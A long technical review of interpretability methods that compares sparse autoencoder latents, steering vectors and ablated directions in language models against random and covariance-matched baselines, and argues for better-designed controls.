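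They trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers and used two measures. Coverage finds the latent that best predicts each fact about the board and averages the F1 scores of these latents. Reconstruction first uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate some fact. It then predicts whole boards in another 1,000 games from these latents alone, again scored by F1. The best results were:

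| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction separates the two networks almost completely. Coverage separates them less well, partly because it is computed from the best of thousands of latents for each fact, and common facts are easier to match by chance. Chess has 768 combinations of piece and square but at most 32 pieces on the board, so the average fact is true at most 4% of the time. Othello has only 128 combinations, and the average one is true about a quarter of the time, which may explain why the random network's coverage is higher in Othello.

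These results show that an SAE can find things a network has learned, at least in small models with a very regular task. They don't contradict Heap and colleagues, because a high score on these measures requires something that random layers do not compute. The probes' near-perfect scores show that the SAEs missed part of what the trained networks represent. These measures are hard to apply to ordinary text, because nobody has a complete list of facts to check.

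### What this means for comparisons with random directions

An SAE's latents may be much easier to describe than random directions and still reflect nothing the network learned, because they may follow only the tokens in the input.

Paulo and colleagues' comparison in Gemma is open to this objection. Their trained SAEs scored well above a random dictionary on fuzzing, but an SAE trained on a randomised Gemma might beat it by a similar margin. The gap would then be weak evidence of what Gemma had learned. The same objection applies to SAEs with a frozen decoder, because their trained encoders could reach high interpretability scores partly by detecting tokens. Reporting token spread alongside the scores would show how much of the gap comes from latents that detect tokens.

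Bricken and colleagues give another kind of evidence that is harder to attribute to the data. Training an SAE uses only a layer's activations, not the weights that come after it. If a latent also has a sensible effect on the output, that effect must come from the network. To test for such effects in their trained model, they gave a separate language model a description of where a latent fires and asked it to pick out the tokens that the latent makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

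## How strongly a model responds to learned and random directions

Bricken and colleagues tested whether a latent's effect on the output made sense. A simpler test measures only the size of the effect. Researchers push the activations along a direction, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the later activations or the next-token probabilities change. The test needs no description or judge, so it avoids the problems of automated scoring. But the result depends heavily on the choice of random baseline, and a better baseline has undermined two of the early findings.

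### Measuring the response

Adding a multiple of a direction d to the activations x, as in steering, usually changes the length of x, and a model might react to the unusual length rather than to the direction. Some researchers therefore rotate x toward d by an angle θ and keep its length constant:

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta \; x + \sin\theta \, \|x\| \, d_\perp$$

Here d_⊥ is the part of d at right angles to x, scaled to length one.

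Many of these studies measure the change in the output by the KL divergence. If the model gives token i a probability of p_i before the push and q_i after it, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For example, if a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a push that makes them equally likely produces a KL divergence of about 0.37. Other studies measure the distance between a late layer's activations with and without the push.

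### Activation plateaus

Superposition gives a reason to expect a model to respond more strongly to changes along feature directions than along random ones. A network that computes with features in superposition would need to suppress the interference between them, which could otherwise build up from layer to layer. A change in a random direction, which alters many features slightly, should therefore have little effect, while a change of the same size along one feature should have a larger effect.

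As a rough illustration, suppose a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream has 20,000 features in random directions and does not respond to any change of less than 1 in a feature's score. A push of length 1 along one feature is enough to produce a response. A push of the same length in an isotropic random direction changes a typical feature's score by about 1/√768, or 0.036, and the most affected feature's score by about 0.15. It would have to be about seven times as long to produce a response.

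Heimersheim and Mendel tested this reasoning on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. They took ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's activations at an early layer toward random points. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves a vector by about two thirds of its length. When they started from a random point instead of a real activation, the output began to change immediately. Researchers call the region around a real activation where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

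The plateaus seem to come from the MLP blocks. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved gradually between GPT-2 Large's activations for two sentences, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first sentence's output for much of the way, then switched abruptly to the second's. For other pairs, it changed steadily. The plateaus were flatter when there were more layers between the changed activations and the measurement. Freezing the attention blocks' outputs had little effect on the plateaus, but freezing the MLP blocks' outputs removed them completely.

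These results don't show that the plateaus exist to correct interference. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post pointed out that a model that gives correct answers has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so one would expect plateaus around real activations even without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether superposition is present, but replied that the commenter's argument doesn't explain how the model suppresses small disturbances.

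### SAE errors and the isotropic baseline

Two studies from spring 2024 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about SAEs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey described training an SAE on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. On inputs where a latent was active, Lindsey set its strength to zero or doubled it, then compared the increase in the model's loss with the increase caused by other disturbances of similar size. The preliminary results suggested that SAE directions are "high-leverage", meaning that changes along them affect the output more than those other disturbances do. Removing a latent had a much larger effect than doubling it.

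If an SAE captures what a model uses, its reconstruction error should have little effect on the model's output. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this by replacing GPT-2 small's activations x with their reconstructions x̂ and comparing the effect with that of moving x the same distance in an isotropic random direction. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did, measured by average KL divergence over 2 million tokens. For attention block outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

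SAEs with a sparsity penalty tend to make activations too short, but Gurnee found that this did not explain the gap. The build-up of errors over many tokens did not explain it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activations of a single token. Many individual reconstructions were about as harmful as random errors of the same size, but others were far more harmful than any of 500 random errors.

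The use of an isotropic baseline could explain both Lindsey's result, which made SAEs look good, and Gurnee's, which made them look bad. Isotropic directions overlap little with the high-variance directions, which the model probably depends on more. Latents and reconstruction errors could therefore both have larger effects than isotropic directions without being unusual. Lindsey recognised this weakness and also tried a stronger baseline.

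It doesn't take much to produce a gap like Gurnee's. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 dimensions, an isotropic push has 1% of its squared length in the ten high-variance components, and a covariance-matched push has nearly half. If a given amount of squared length changes the output 5.5 times as much in those components as elsewhere, the covariance-matched push has about three times the effect of the isotropic one. An SAE error distributed similarly across the components would look about three times as harmful as a random error, even if it were otherwise arbitrary.

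Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test with covariance-matched random directions. The SAE errors were again much more harmful than isotropic random errors, but most of the difference disappeared when the random errors were covariance-matched. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with different L0 all had nearly the same effect as covariance-matched errors of the same size. At other layers, their effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, according to a longer write-up of the experiments.

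This removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, but the errors still aren't random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same contexts as smaller ones. Gurnee therefore seems to have been right to suspect that SAEs make systematic errors, even though the size of the errors' effect was weak evidence for it.

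The new baseline also weakened one of Heimersheim and Mendel's findings. They had reported that pushing an activation toward another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it toward a random point. They took this as evidence that the model is more sensitive to features, because the difference between two real activations should involve relatively few of them. But both pushes also subtract the original activation, and the gap almost disappeared with Lee and Heimersheim's directions, which don't subtract it. Heimersheim then noted in the original post that the difference might be largely a baseline effect, but did not withdraw the finding about plateaus.

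### SAE latents against covariance-matched directions

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed GPT-2's activations along the decoder vectors of individual latents. They chose latents that were not active in the current text, so that a push would introduce something new. All the SAE directions they tested had a larger average effect than isotropic directions. Some had a larger effect than covariance-matched directions and others a smaller one, depending on the SAE.

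SAEs with a lower L0 had directions with larger effects. Sparser SAEs may find directions that are more important to the model's computation. The longer write-up also suggests that these directions may be closer to the leading principal components. An SAE that can use only 20 latents per token must explain a lot of variance with each one, so it may learn high-variance directions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A covariance-matched baseline has about the right variance on average but doesn't match the variance of each latent.

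At an L0 of about 30, end-to-end SAE directions had the smallest effects on the model's output of the three types tested. This is surprising because an end-to-end SAE, unlike an ordinary one, is trained to keep the output the same when its reconstruction replaces the activations, which should favor directions with particularly large effects on the output. Directions from a variant that is also trained to match the activations of later layers had effects closer to those of ordinary SAE directions, especially for longer pushes. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end directions have smaller effects because they are more isotropic. They also warn that comparing the types at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

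Combinations of latents gave mixed results as well. In the experiment that pushed real activations toward artificial ones, Giglemiani and colleagues recorded the step at which activations in the last layer changed fastest. Each step had a length of 0.5:

| Target of the push | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Latents matched on strength, firing rate and cosines | 43.5 |
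| Latents matched on strength and firing rate | 49.6 |
| Covariance-matched random point | 52.5 |

All four directions subtract the original activation, so this shared component can't explain the differences. But the targets were at different distances from the original activation. When the researchers scaled the steps to the distance of the target, the gap between the two kinds of latent combination shrank.

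Giglemiani and colleagues then started from the artificial activations instead of pushing toward them. The artificial activations had less pronounced plateaus than real ones, even when the latents were also matched on cosines. SAE reconstruction error contributed little to this difference, the researchers found. The model therefore responds differently when it starts from real activations than when it starts from the best combinations of latents they could build, although pushing toward either has a similar effect.

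### Contrastive directions

A preliminary study posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026 compared SAE latents with contrastive directions, which are more likely to represent something specific in the model. Each contrastive direction was the difference between the average activations for two sets of 30 matched prompts that differed in one property: English or Mandarin text, Python or Haskell code, or male or female subjects.

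They then rotated the activations of ten new prompts from one set toward the other, keeping each activation's length constant. They did this at an early layer of Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated web texts, so they already tended toward high-variance directions. For the SAE directions, they used the ten latents most active on each prompt.

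Rotating toward the contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than rotating toward the random ones. In most cases, the SAE directions behaved much like the random ones. The same was true of randomly chosen latents and latents active on the opposite set of prompts. The contrastive directions still had a stronger effect when the researchers added the direction instead of rotating, intervened at layer 8 instead of layer 2, or measured KL divergence or cosine distance. The researchers concluded that the results were evidence against SAEs finding the features that models compute with.

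There are at least two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, the contrastive directions represent very broad properties. Switching from English to Mandarin changes nearly every likely next token, whereas a latent for one topic may properly have little effect on most prompts. Second, a vector from English to Mandarin also points away from English, and the researchers applied it to English prompts. It therefore partly erases something present in the input, as do the directions that subtract the original activation. Pushing further along an already active latent instead strengthens what is there, and Lindsey found that doubling a latent has much less effect than removing it. Latents from the opposite set add something new but don't necessarily remove anything. These differences might explain some of the gap.

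### Pure directions and mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) avoided part of this problem by using unrelated web texts as inputs. They also tested whether a model responds more readily to a pure direction than to a mixture of two such directions, rather than comparing raw response strengths, which can differ greatly between directions. Measured by KL divergence, a model was up to about 70 times as responsive to one direction they tested as to another.

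For each pair of directions, they measured how far they had to push along either one before the later activations changed by a set amount. Call these distances s₁ and s₂. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures with weights cos φ and sin φ. If s is the distance for a mixture, they fitted an exponent p to the equation

$$\left(\frac{s\cos\varphi}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s\sin\varphi}{s_2}\right)^p = 1$$

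If s₁ and s₂ are equal and p is 2, every mixture of the two directions needs a push of the same length as either direction alone. If p is larger, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long. As p goes to infinity, the model responds only when the push along at least one of the two directions passes a threshold, and an even mixture needs a push 41% longer.

The following results are for Gemma-2-9B. The last column applies the formula above to the average exponent and is not in the paper:

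| Directions | Average p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Optimised for a large response | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | Under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | Under 1% |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | Under 1% |

SAE latents looked much like random directions when judged by response strength, but here they are closer to contrastive directions. The evidence for latents is limited to the 33 most active ones of one SAE in one model, while the result for contrastive directions held in all six models tested. Directions that an algorithm chose for their large effects had a lower average exponent than the contrastive ones, so a strong response and a preference for pure directions seem to be different properties.

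The two random controls provide limited information because their exponents were almost certain to be near 2. A mixture of two random directions is another random direction of the same kind, so there is no reason to expect the model to respond more strongly to the pure ones. Principal components are a better control because a mixture of two components is not itself a component. Their exponent could therefore have been higher, but it was not.

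Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret an exponent p above 2 as consistent with error correction that protects features. With p = 2, the response depends on the push v only through a quadratic form vᵀAv, which cannot favour more separate directions than the layer has dimensions. Superposition requires the model to favour more directions than that. They also tested a small denoising network with known features. Its exponents were 3 to 3.4 for the true features, but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8. The low exponents in language models could therefore mean that the candidate directions only approximate the true features.

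However, the result could also reflect where real activations lie. A push toward Mandarin or Haskell moves activations toward those produced by a familiar kind of input, but a push halfway between the two may not. If the model pulls unfamiliar activations back toward familiar ones, mixtures would need a longer push even without a separate error-correction mechanism for each feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge a similar alternative.

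### The weights that compute a direction

All these experiments concern what a model does with a direction after the layer where it appears. In *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, Banuel Dabbah and Boag (2024) studied how much the weights that compute a direction can vary before the direction's score changes. If the network has a dedicated mechanism for computing a feature, one might expect fewer weight changes to preserve the feature's score than to preserve a random direction's score.

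Their measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. Suppose a loss is zero at the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings where the loss is still below ε. For small ε, leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The larger λ is, the faster the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. If the loss is the sum of the squared changes in k weights and doesn't depend on the others, λ is k/2. λ is therefore a rough measure of how many weights affect the loss. Banuel Dabbah and Boag used the average squared change in a direction's score as the loss, after setting scores below one standard deviation to zero.

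They estimated λ for 500 SAE latents and 500 random directions at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. λ averaged 60.7 for the latents and 21.9 for the random directions, and the best single cut-off between the two groups misclassified 0.4% of the directions. A variant that measured changes in the model's output instead of the score separated the groups less well, with averages of 52.7 and 47.8 and an error rate of 8.5%.

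This is strong evidence that the two groups differ, but not necessarily that the latents are features. In a comment on the post, Heimersheim objected that random directions were probably a weak baseline because the covariance of the activations is uneven. Combinations of SAE latents, or directions toward other real activations, would be stronger baselines. The same change in the weights will usually change the score more along a high-variance direction. In theory, multiplying the loss by a constant leaves λ unchanged, but Banuel Dabbah and Boag estimated λ by sampling with hand-chosen settings, so differences in scale could still have affected the estimates.

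The theory also makes no clear prediction. Another commenter argued that random directions might have the higher coefficients, because each one mixes many features and damaging the computation of any of those features would change the direction's score. Banuel Dabbah and Boag replied that they had not been sure what to expect, and that the result favoured the view that each feature has its own mechanism in addition to influences shared by all directions.

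A simpler measure did nearly as well. It is the KL divergence caused by replacing a direction's score with its average on the 16 inputs where it was highest, and its best cut-off misclassified 1% of the directions. Using only the top inputs separated the groups much better than averaging over all the data. This test has a similar weakness, because the replacement changes the activations more along directions with larger scores.

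### Whether a weak response rules out a feature

If a model never responds to a direction in any context, it doesn't use that direction. A weak average response on a few prompts is much weaker evidence that the direction is unused, because its effect may depend on context. A feature for closing brackets, for example, might matter a great deal in computer code and hardly at all in a news story. The advantage of using top inputs in Banuel Dabbah and Boag's test fits this explanation, although differences in the size of the change could have contributed.

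Latents can also differ in their normal strength. Suppose one latent usually has a strength of 3 and another 30. A push of length 10 is over three times the first latent's normal strength but only a third of the second's, so the second may look unimportant because the push was too small. Lindsey avoided this by changing each latent in proportion to its strength.

A model can also respond weakly to a direction because it is slightly wrong. If an SAE latent has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a true feature, 36% of its squared length lies in other directions, which the model may suppress. That would be a fault in the SAE, but a smaller one than missing the feature entirely. End-to-end SAEs give another reason not to treat response strength as a measure of quality, since they preserve the model's output better at a given L0 but their directions have smaller effects.

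Searching for directions with a strong response, or a high exponent p, is not a reliable way to find features. Covariance-matched random directions can have large effects without representing anything in particular. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximised p and found some with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

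## Steering with random vectors as a control

Experiments on response strength measure any change in a model's output. Steering experiments usually look for one particular change, such as more Chinese text or more correct answers, and researchers often treat that change as evidence that the vector they added represents something. But adding a large enough vector in any direction can change how often a model does a particular thing. The model may write shorter stories, stop following the answer format, or switch from Chinese to English. Researchers can steer with random vectors of the same length to estimate how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model.

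### What the comparison separates

Steering replaces the activations h with h + αv. The control keeps the layer, the tokens and the strength α the same, and rescales a random vector r to the length of v:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad h'_{\text{rand}} = h + \alpha \frac{\|v\|}{\|r\|}\, r$$

Let E(0) be the average outcome without steering, E(v) the average with the chosen vector, and E(r) the average over random vectors. Then

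$$E(v) - E(0) = [E(r) - E(0)] + [E(v) - E(r)]$$

The first bracket estimates the effect of the disturbance, and the second estimates the effect of the chosen direction. If a model gives polite answers 40% of the time without steering, 45% with random vectors and 70% with v, the disturbance accounts for 5 points of the 30-point increase and the direction for the other 25.

The equation is always true, but this reading assumes that v and r disturb the model equally. Equal length does not guarantee that, because a model can respond much more strongly to one direction than to another. If v disturbs the model more than r does, the second bracket also includes some of the disturbance.

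Steering both forwards and backwards provides a check that needs no random vector. Suppose the disturbance changes the outcome by D whichever way one pushes, while the direction itself adds S forwards and subtracts S backwards. The two observed changes are then Δ₊ = D + S and Δ₋ = D − S, so

$$D = \frac{\Delta_+ + \Delta_-}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{2}$$

### Steering the events in a story

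Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used both kinds of control. They trained a linear probe on the activations of OLMo-3.1-32B to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changes the relations between characters. They then added the probe's direction at every token while the model wrote new stories. Another language model labelled the events without any information about how the stories had been steered. The control was a single random vector, perpendicular to the probe direction and of the same length.

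The table shows the percentage-point change in the average share of social events, with 100 stories per condition. Strength is measured in standard deviations of the activations along the probe direction. The paper does not report the random vector's effects at strengths 4 and 8, but they can be calculated from the other columns.

| Strength | Random vs. unsteered | Forwards vs. unsteered | Forwards vs. random | Backwards vs. unsteered | Backwards vs. random |
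|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.8 | +5.9 | +8.6 | −5.6 | −2.9 |
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.6 | +6.7 | −13.7 | −10.6 |
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | +23.7 | −24.4 | −17.8 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | +33.9 | −32.7 | −24.9 |

At the two highest strengths, the random vector produced about a quarter of the drop in score that backward steering did. It also lowered the score when the researchers were trying to raise it, so forward steering looks better against the random vector than against no steering. At strength 8, forward steering was significantly better than the random vector (p = 0.006) but not significantly different from no steering (p = 0.15). Reporting only the comparison with the random vector would make forward steering look successful, although nearly half of that gap came from the random vector lowering the score.

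In the forwards-and-backwards check, the estimated disturbance is −3.6 points at strength 16 and −3.3 at strength 32, and the estimated directional effect is 20.7 points at strength 16 and 29.4 at strength 32. Both disturbance estimates are smaller than the random vector's effects. One reason may be that social events made up only about 40% of the events in unsteered stories, so backward steering had limited room to lower the share. Either way, most of the effect in OLMo depends on the direction.

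The small p-values reflect variation between stories, not between random vectors, and Jung and colleagues describe the single vector as a limited control.

Their pilot study on Gemma-4-31B shows a more serious weakness of matching by length. At strength 8, steering lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points forwards and 13.9 points backwards. The formulas above give a disturbance of −12.8 points and a directional effect of only 1.1 points. The annotating model judged that 22 of the 30 stories steered forwards and 29 of the 30 steered backwards had degenerated, but none of those steered with the random vector had, even though it was the same length. A researcher who had steered only backwards would probably have seen a large drop compared with the random vector, and might have concluded that the direction controlled social events.

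### Steering between languages

The chosen direction also accounted for most of the improvement when Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages. The prompt contained worked examples in English followed by a question in one of 12 other languages. For each language, the steering vector was the average difference between activations on text in that language and on matching English text. Kirtane and Huang also tried vectors from other languages and random vectors, all rescaled to the length of the language's own vector:

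| Vector added | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01% | – |
| Most distant language's | 62.10% | 22% |
| Random, average of three | 62.43% | 29% |
| Closest language's | 63.59% | 53% |
| The language's own | 65.87% | 100% |

Random vectors reproduced 1.4 of the 4.9 points gained. This gain may be partly luck, because 1.4 points is about 14 questions out of 1,008 (the scores imply 84 test questions per language).

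The distant language's vector is in some ways a better control than the random one. It is computed from real activations by the same procedure as the right vector, so it should also tend to point in directions along which activations vary a lot. It did no better than the random vectors, so it is less likely that the right vector works only because of that tendency.

Random vectors did relatively better on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They reproduced 68% of the gain in Llama, 73% in Qwen2.5-7B and 33% in Qwen2.5-14B, but the total gains were only 0.7 to 2.9 points. These random vectors had length one rather than the length of the language vectors, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those for MGSM.

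Kirtane and Huang attribute the small gap to their search over settings. For each language, the search chose from 96 combinations of layer, strength and token positions, using a separate set of validation questions. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" too often in Urdu. With a random vector, some of the 96 combinations will happen to make that answer less likely, and the search will tend to pick one of them. The improvement can carry over to new questions even though the vector has nothing to do with Urdu.

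Random vectors had much less effect in an experiment from *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), which measured the language of the model's reply. Srivastav compared random vectors with a "language axis" of the same length, the principal component that best separated activations on English and Chinese text. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering towards Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the random control. Steering towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random control reduced it to 86.6%.

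An isotropic random vector is a weak control for a leading principal component, and another component with similar variance would have been stricter. But high variance alone would hardly explain why the replies switched to Chinese in particular.

In some larger Qwen models, however, random vectors also caused substantial drift towards English. This complicates one of the study's main findings, that steering towards English is easier than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, for example, 82.5% of replies across all settings tried counted as successful when the target was English, but only 6.6% when it was Chinese. If the model tends to return to English whenever something disturbs it, almost any vector would produce some of the success in steering towards English.

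The measure may add to the problem because it counts Chinese characters, so nonsense in the Latin alphabet is counted as English. Srivastav excluded highly repetitive replies from the success rates, but other kinds of nonsense could still count as successes. The control therefore has to test steering toward Chinese and toward English separately, since a random vector that has no effect on English replies may still change Chinese ones.

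A separate test of 200 science questions shows that language alone is a poor measure of whether steering succeeded. At a moderate steering strength, Qwen 3.5-2B reasoned in Chinese on 98% of the questions and answered 80.5% correctly, down from 92% without steering. At a high strength, it used Chinese on every question but never gave a valid answer.

### When the strength adapts to the input

In all these studies, a vector's strength stayed the same throughout a reply. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* lets it vary from token to token:

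$$h' = h + (c \cdot h + b)\, v$$

Training adjusts c and b in every layer to make the desired responses to ten prompts more likely. The vector v and the model's own weights stay fixed.

Adaptive strength made random directions much more effective. These are average gains over the unsteered model, in percentage points, across 11 tasks and four models:

| Direction | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength |
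|---|---|---|
| From a probe trained on the concept | 42.8 | 55.8 |
| Random | 5.4 | 38.5 |

Random directions reproduced about 13% of the probe direction's gain when the steering strength was fixed and 69% when it was adaptive. With adaptive strength, they came close to what the probe direction achieved at a fixed strength.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this is possible. Let g_t be the slope of the training loss with respect to the activations at token t. A small push of strength s_t along v at each token changes the total loss by about

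$$\sum_t s_t \,(g_t \cdot v)$$

If v is random, g_t · v will be positive at some tokens and negative at others, so a fixed strength helps at some and hurts at others, and the effects mostly cancel. An adaptive strength can change sign from token to token. If g_t · v is 0.1 at one token and −0.1 at another, a fixed strength of 1 leaves the total loss unchanged, but strengths of −1 and 1 respectively lower the loss by 0.1 at each. Training only has to find a c and b that predict the useful sign and size from the current activations.

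It has plenty of freedom to do so. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions each, so the method trains 131,104 numbers, compared with one for an ordinary fixed strength. The formula also doesn't limit the size of the push, so the push can grow to make up for a direction's weak effect. This resembles a sparse autoencoder with a frozen random decoder, which learns when to use its random directions but doesn't change them.

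Random directions worked better on some tasks than on others. With adaptive strength, the probe direction and the random direction both raised the rate of correct C++ answers to programming questions by 62 points. But the probe direction raised the score for using overly elaborate vocabulary by 70 points, and the random one by only 7. Perhaps a few well-timed pushes at the start are enough to make a model write C++, and it then continues without help, while an ornate style needs the right kind of push at almost every word. The study did not test this explanation.

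The random directions also remained poor detectors of the concepts. A classifier using only an input's score on a random direction was right about 67% of the time, averaged over layers, tasks and models, compared with about 95% for the probe directions and 50% for guessing. A vector can therefore help steer a model toward a behaviour without representing that behaviour.

Random vectors can alter safety behaviour too, so a change in it is not by itself evidence that a steering vector represents safety.

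Comparing the probe direction at adaptive strength with a random direction at fixed strength would make the probe direction appear to add about 50 points. When both use adaptive strength, the difference is 17 points.

### Controls for narrower claims

Some steering experiments test whether the model reports that its activations were changed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. Random vectors were less effective, but they also led the models to report injected thoughts in some cases. Reporting an injected thought may therefore require only a general sensitivity to unusual activations. Naming the right concept is stronger evidence that the direction matters, because a random vector has no intended concept to name.

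In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomised the target of the steering instead of its direction. They gave language models long strings of letters from artificial processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor would track how likely each hidden state is. The researchers found a subspace of the activations from which they could read these probabilities, then changed the activations to encode different ones. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new probabilities.

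As a control, they inserted a random set of probabilities into the same subspace, and the predictions did not move towards the original target. This rules out the explanation that any change within the subspace would have produced the result, which a control using a random vector in the full activation space could not have ruled out. It doesn't test whether this subspace works better than a random one.

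A comparison with random vectors also can't show whether steering is better than the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a steering benchmark, compares SAE latents with prompting, fine-tuning and directions fitted to labelled examples, rather than with random vectors. Prompting did best, and the SAE latents were not competitive. That is a reason to prefer other methods, but it doesn't show how much better the latents are than random vectors. *Many Are My Names* addressed that question more directly by comparing selected latents with random vectors.

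A steering vector can look much more effective when compared with random vectors than when compared with prompting. Srivastav's language axis was far better than random vectors at making Qwen 3.5-2B answer in Chinese. But at the setting used for a comparison with prompting, steering succeeded 90% of the time and asking for Chinese succeeded 83%. Doing both raised the rate to 95%.

### What a sound steering control needs

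A steering study should report results without steering as well as with random vectors. In the story experiment, for example, forward steering beat the random vector partly because the random vector lowered the score. A study also needs enough random vectors to show how much their effects vary.

If researchers search over 96 settings or train an adaptive strength for the chosen vector, they should do the same for each random vector. If this takes too much compute, they can fix the settings in advance for all vectors, but the results will then be less informative about how well each vector could work.

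Matching the vectors' lengths is a reasonable start, but researchers should also measure the damage directly, for example by counting incoherent replies and invalid answers. If the chosen vector does more damage than the random ones, they can compare the vectors again at strengths that do equal damage. When the outcome can move both ways, they can also steer backwards, which takes little work and would have exposed the problem in Gemma without any random vectors.

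At least one control vector should be produced by the same procedure as the chosen vector but for a different target, such as a distant language.

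## Removing a direction and removing a random one

Steering can show that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. To test reliance, researchers remove the direction and look for something the model can no longer do. The usual control is to remove a random direction, but this is a very weak control because a random direction accounts for so little of the activations that removing it does almost nothing.

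### The operation and its variants

Ablating a single direction v, as before, replaces the activations h with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Everything at right angles to v stays the same. To remove k perpendicular directions at once, one makes them the columns of an n × k matrix V:

$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

Here Vᵀh is the list of k scores, and multiplying it by V gives the part of h that lies in the subspace. To set the scores to their averages instead of zero, one subtracts only the deviation from the mean activation μ:

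$$h' = h - VV^\top (h - \mu)$$

Both versions remove all variation along the chosen directions, but zeroing also shifts every activation by the same amount. If the scores on v average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, zeroing moves a typical activation by about 10, and the mean version moves it by about 1. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), a study of how an image network represents quantities, uses the mean version to avoid this shift. The researchers read the quantities with a fixed decoder, which the shift could have disrupted even if no relevant information had been lost.

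Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that setting neurons to zero did less damage to their image networks than setting them to their mean, possibly because a neuron with a ReLU often outputs zero. If a neuron outputs 0 on 90% of images and 5 on the rest, setting it to zero changes its output on only 10% of images, whereas setting it to its mean of 0.5 changes its output on every image.

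### How little a random direction removes

An isotropic random direction in n dimensions captures 1/n of the total variance on average, so removing one deletes that share, and removing k perpendicular ones deletes k/n. In GPT-2 small, where n is 768, setting an activation's score on one such direction to zero typically moves the activation by 3.6% of its length and turns it by about two degrees. Heimersheim and Mendel had to rotate GPT-2's activations by about 40 degrees toward random points before the output changed much.

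Some reported gaps are therefore less impressive than they look. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) fitted directions that separate a concept's examples from others, then removed them in 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing the fitted direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random one reduced it by about 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions. The median ratio was 2,552. But any direction whose removal reduces the separation by 66.3% will have a ratio of 0.663n to the random average, which is about 2,700 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and twice that in a model twice as wide. The ratio therefore largely reflects the width of the models. The 66.3% reduction is also unsurprising, since the directions were fitted to capture the separation.

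A change in behaviour is more informative, because fitting a direction does not guarantee one. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing the fitted direction cut the unwanted behaviour from 44 cases in 100 to 14, while removing a random direction hardly changed how often it occurred. The random removal still altered the wording of 86 of the 100 replies. A tiny change in probabilities can flip a close choice between words, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Counting altered replies would therefore make almost any ablation look important.

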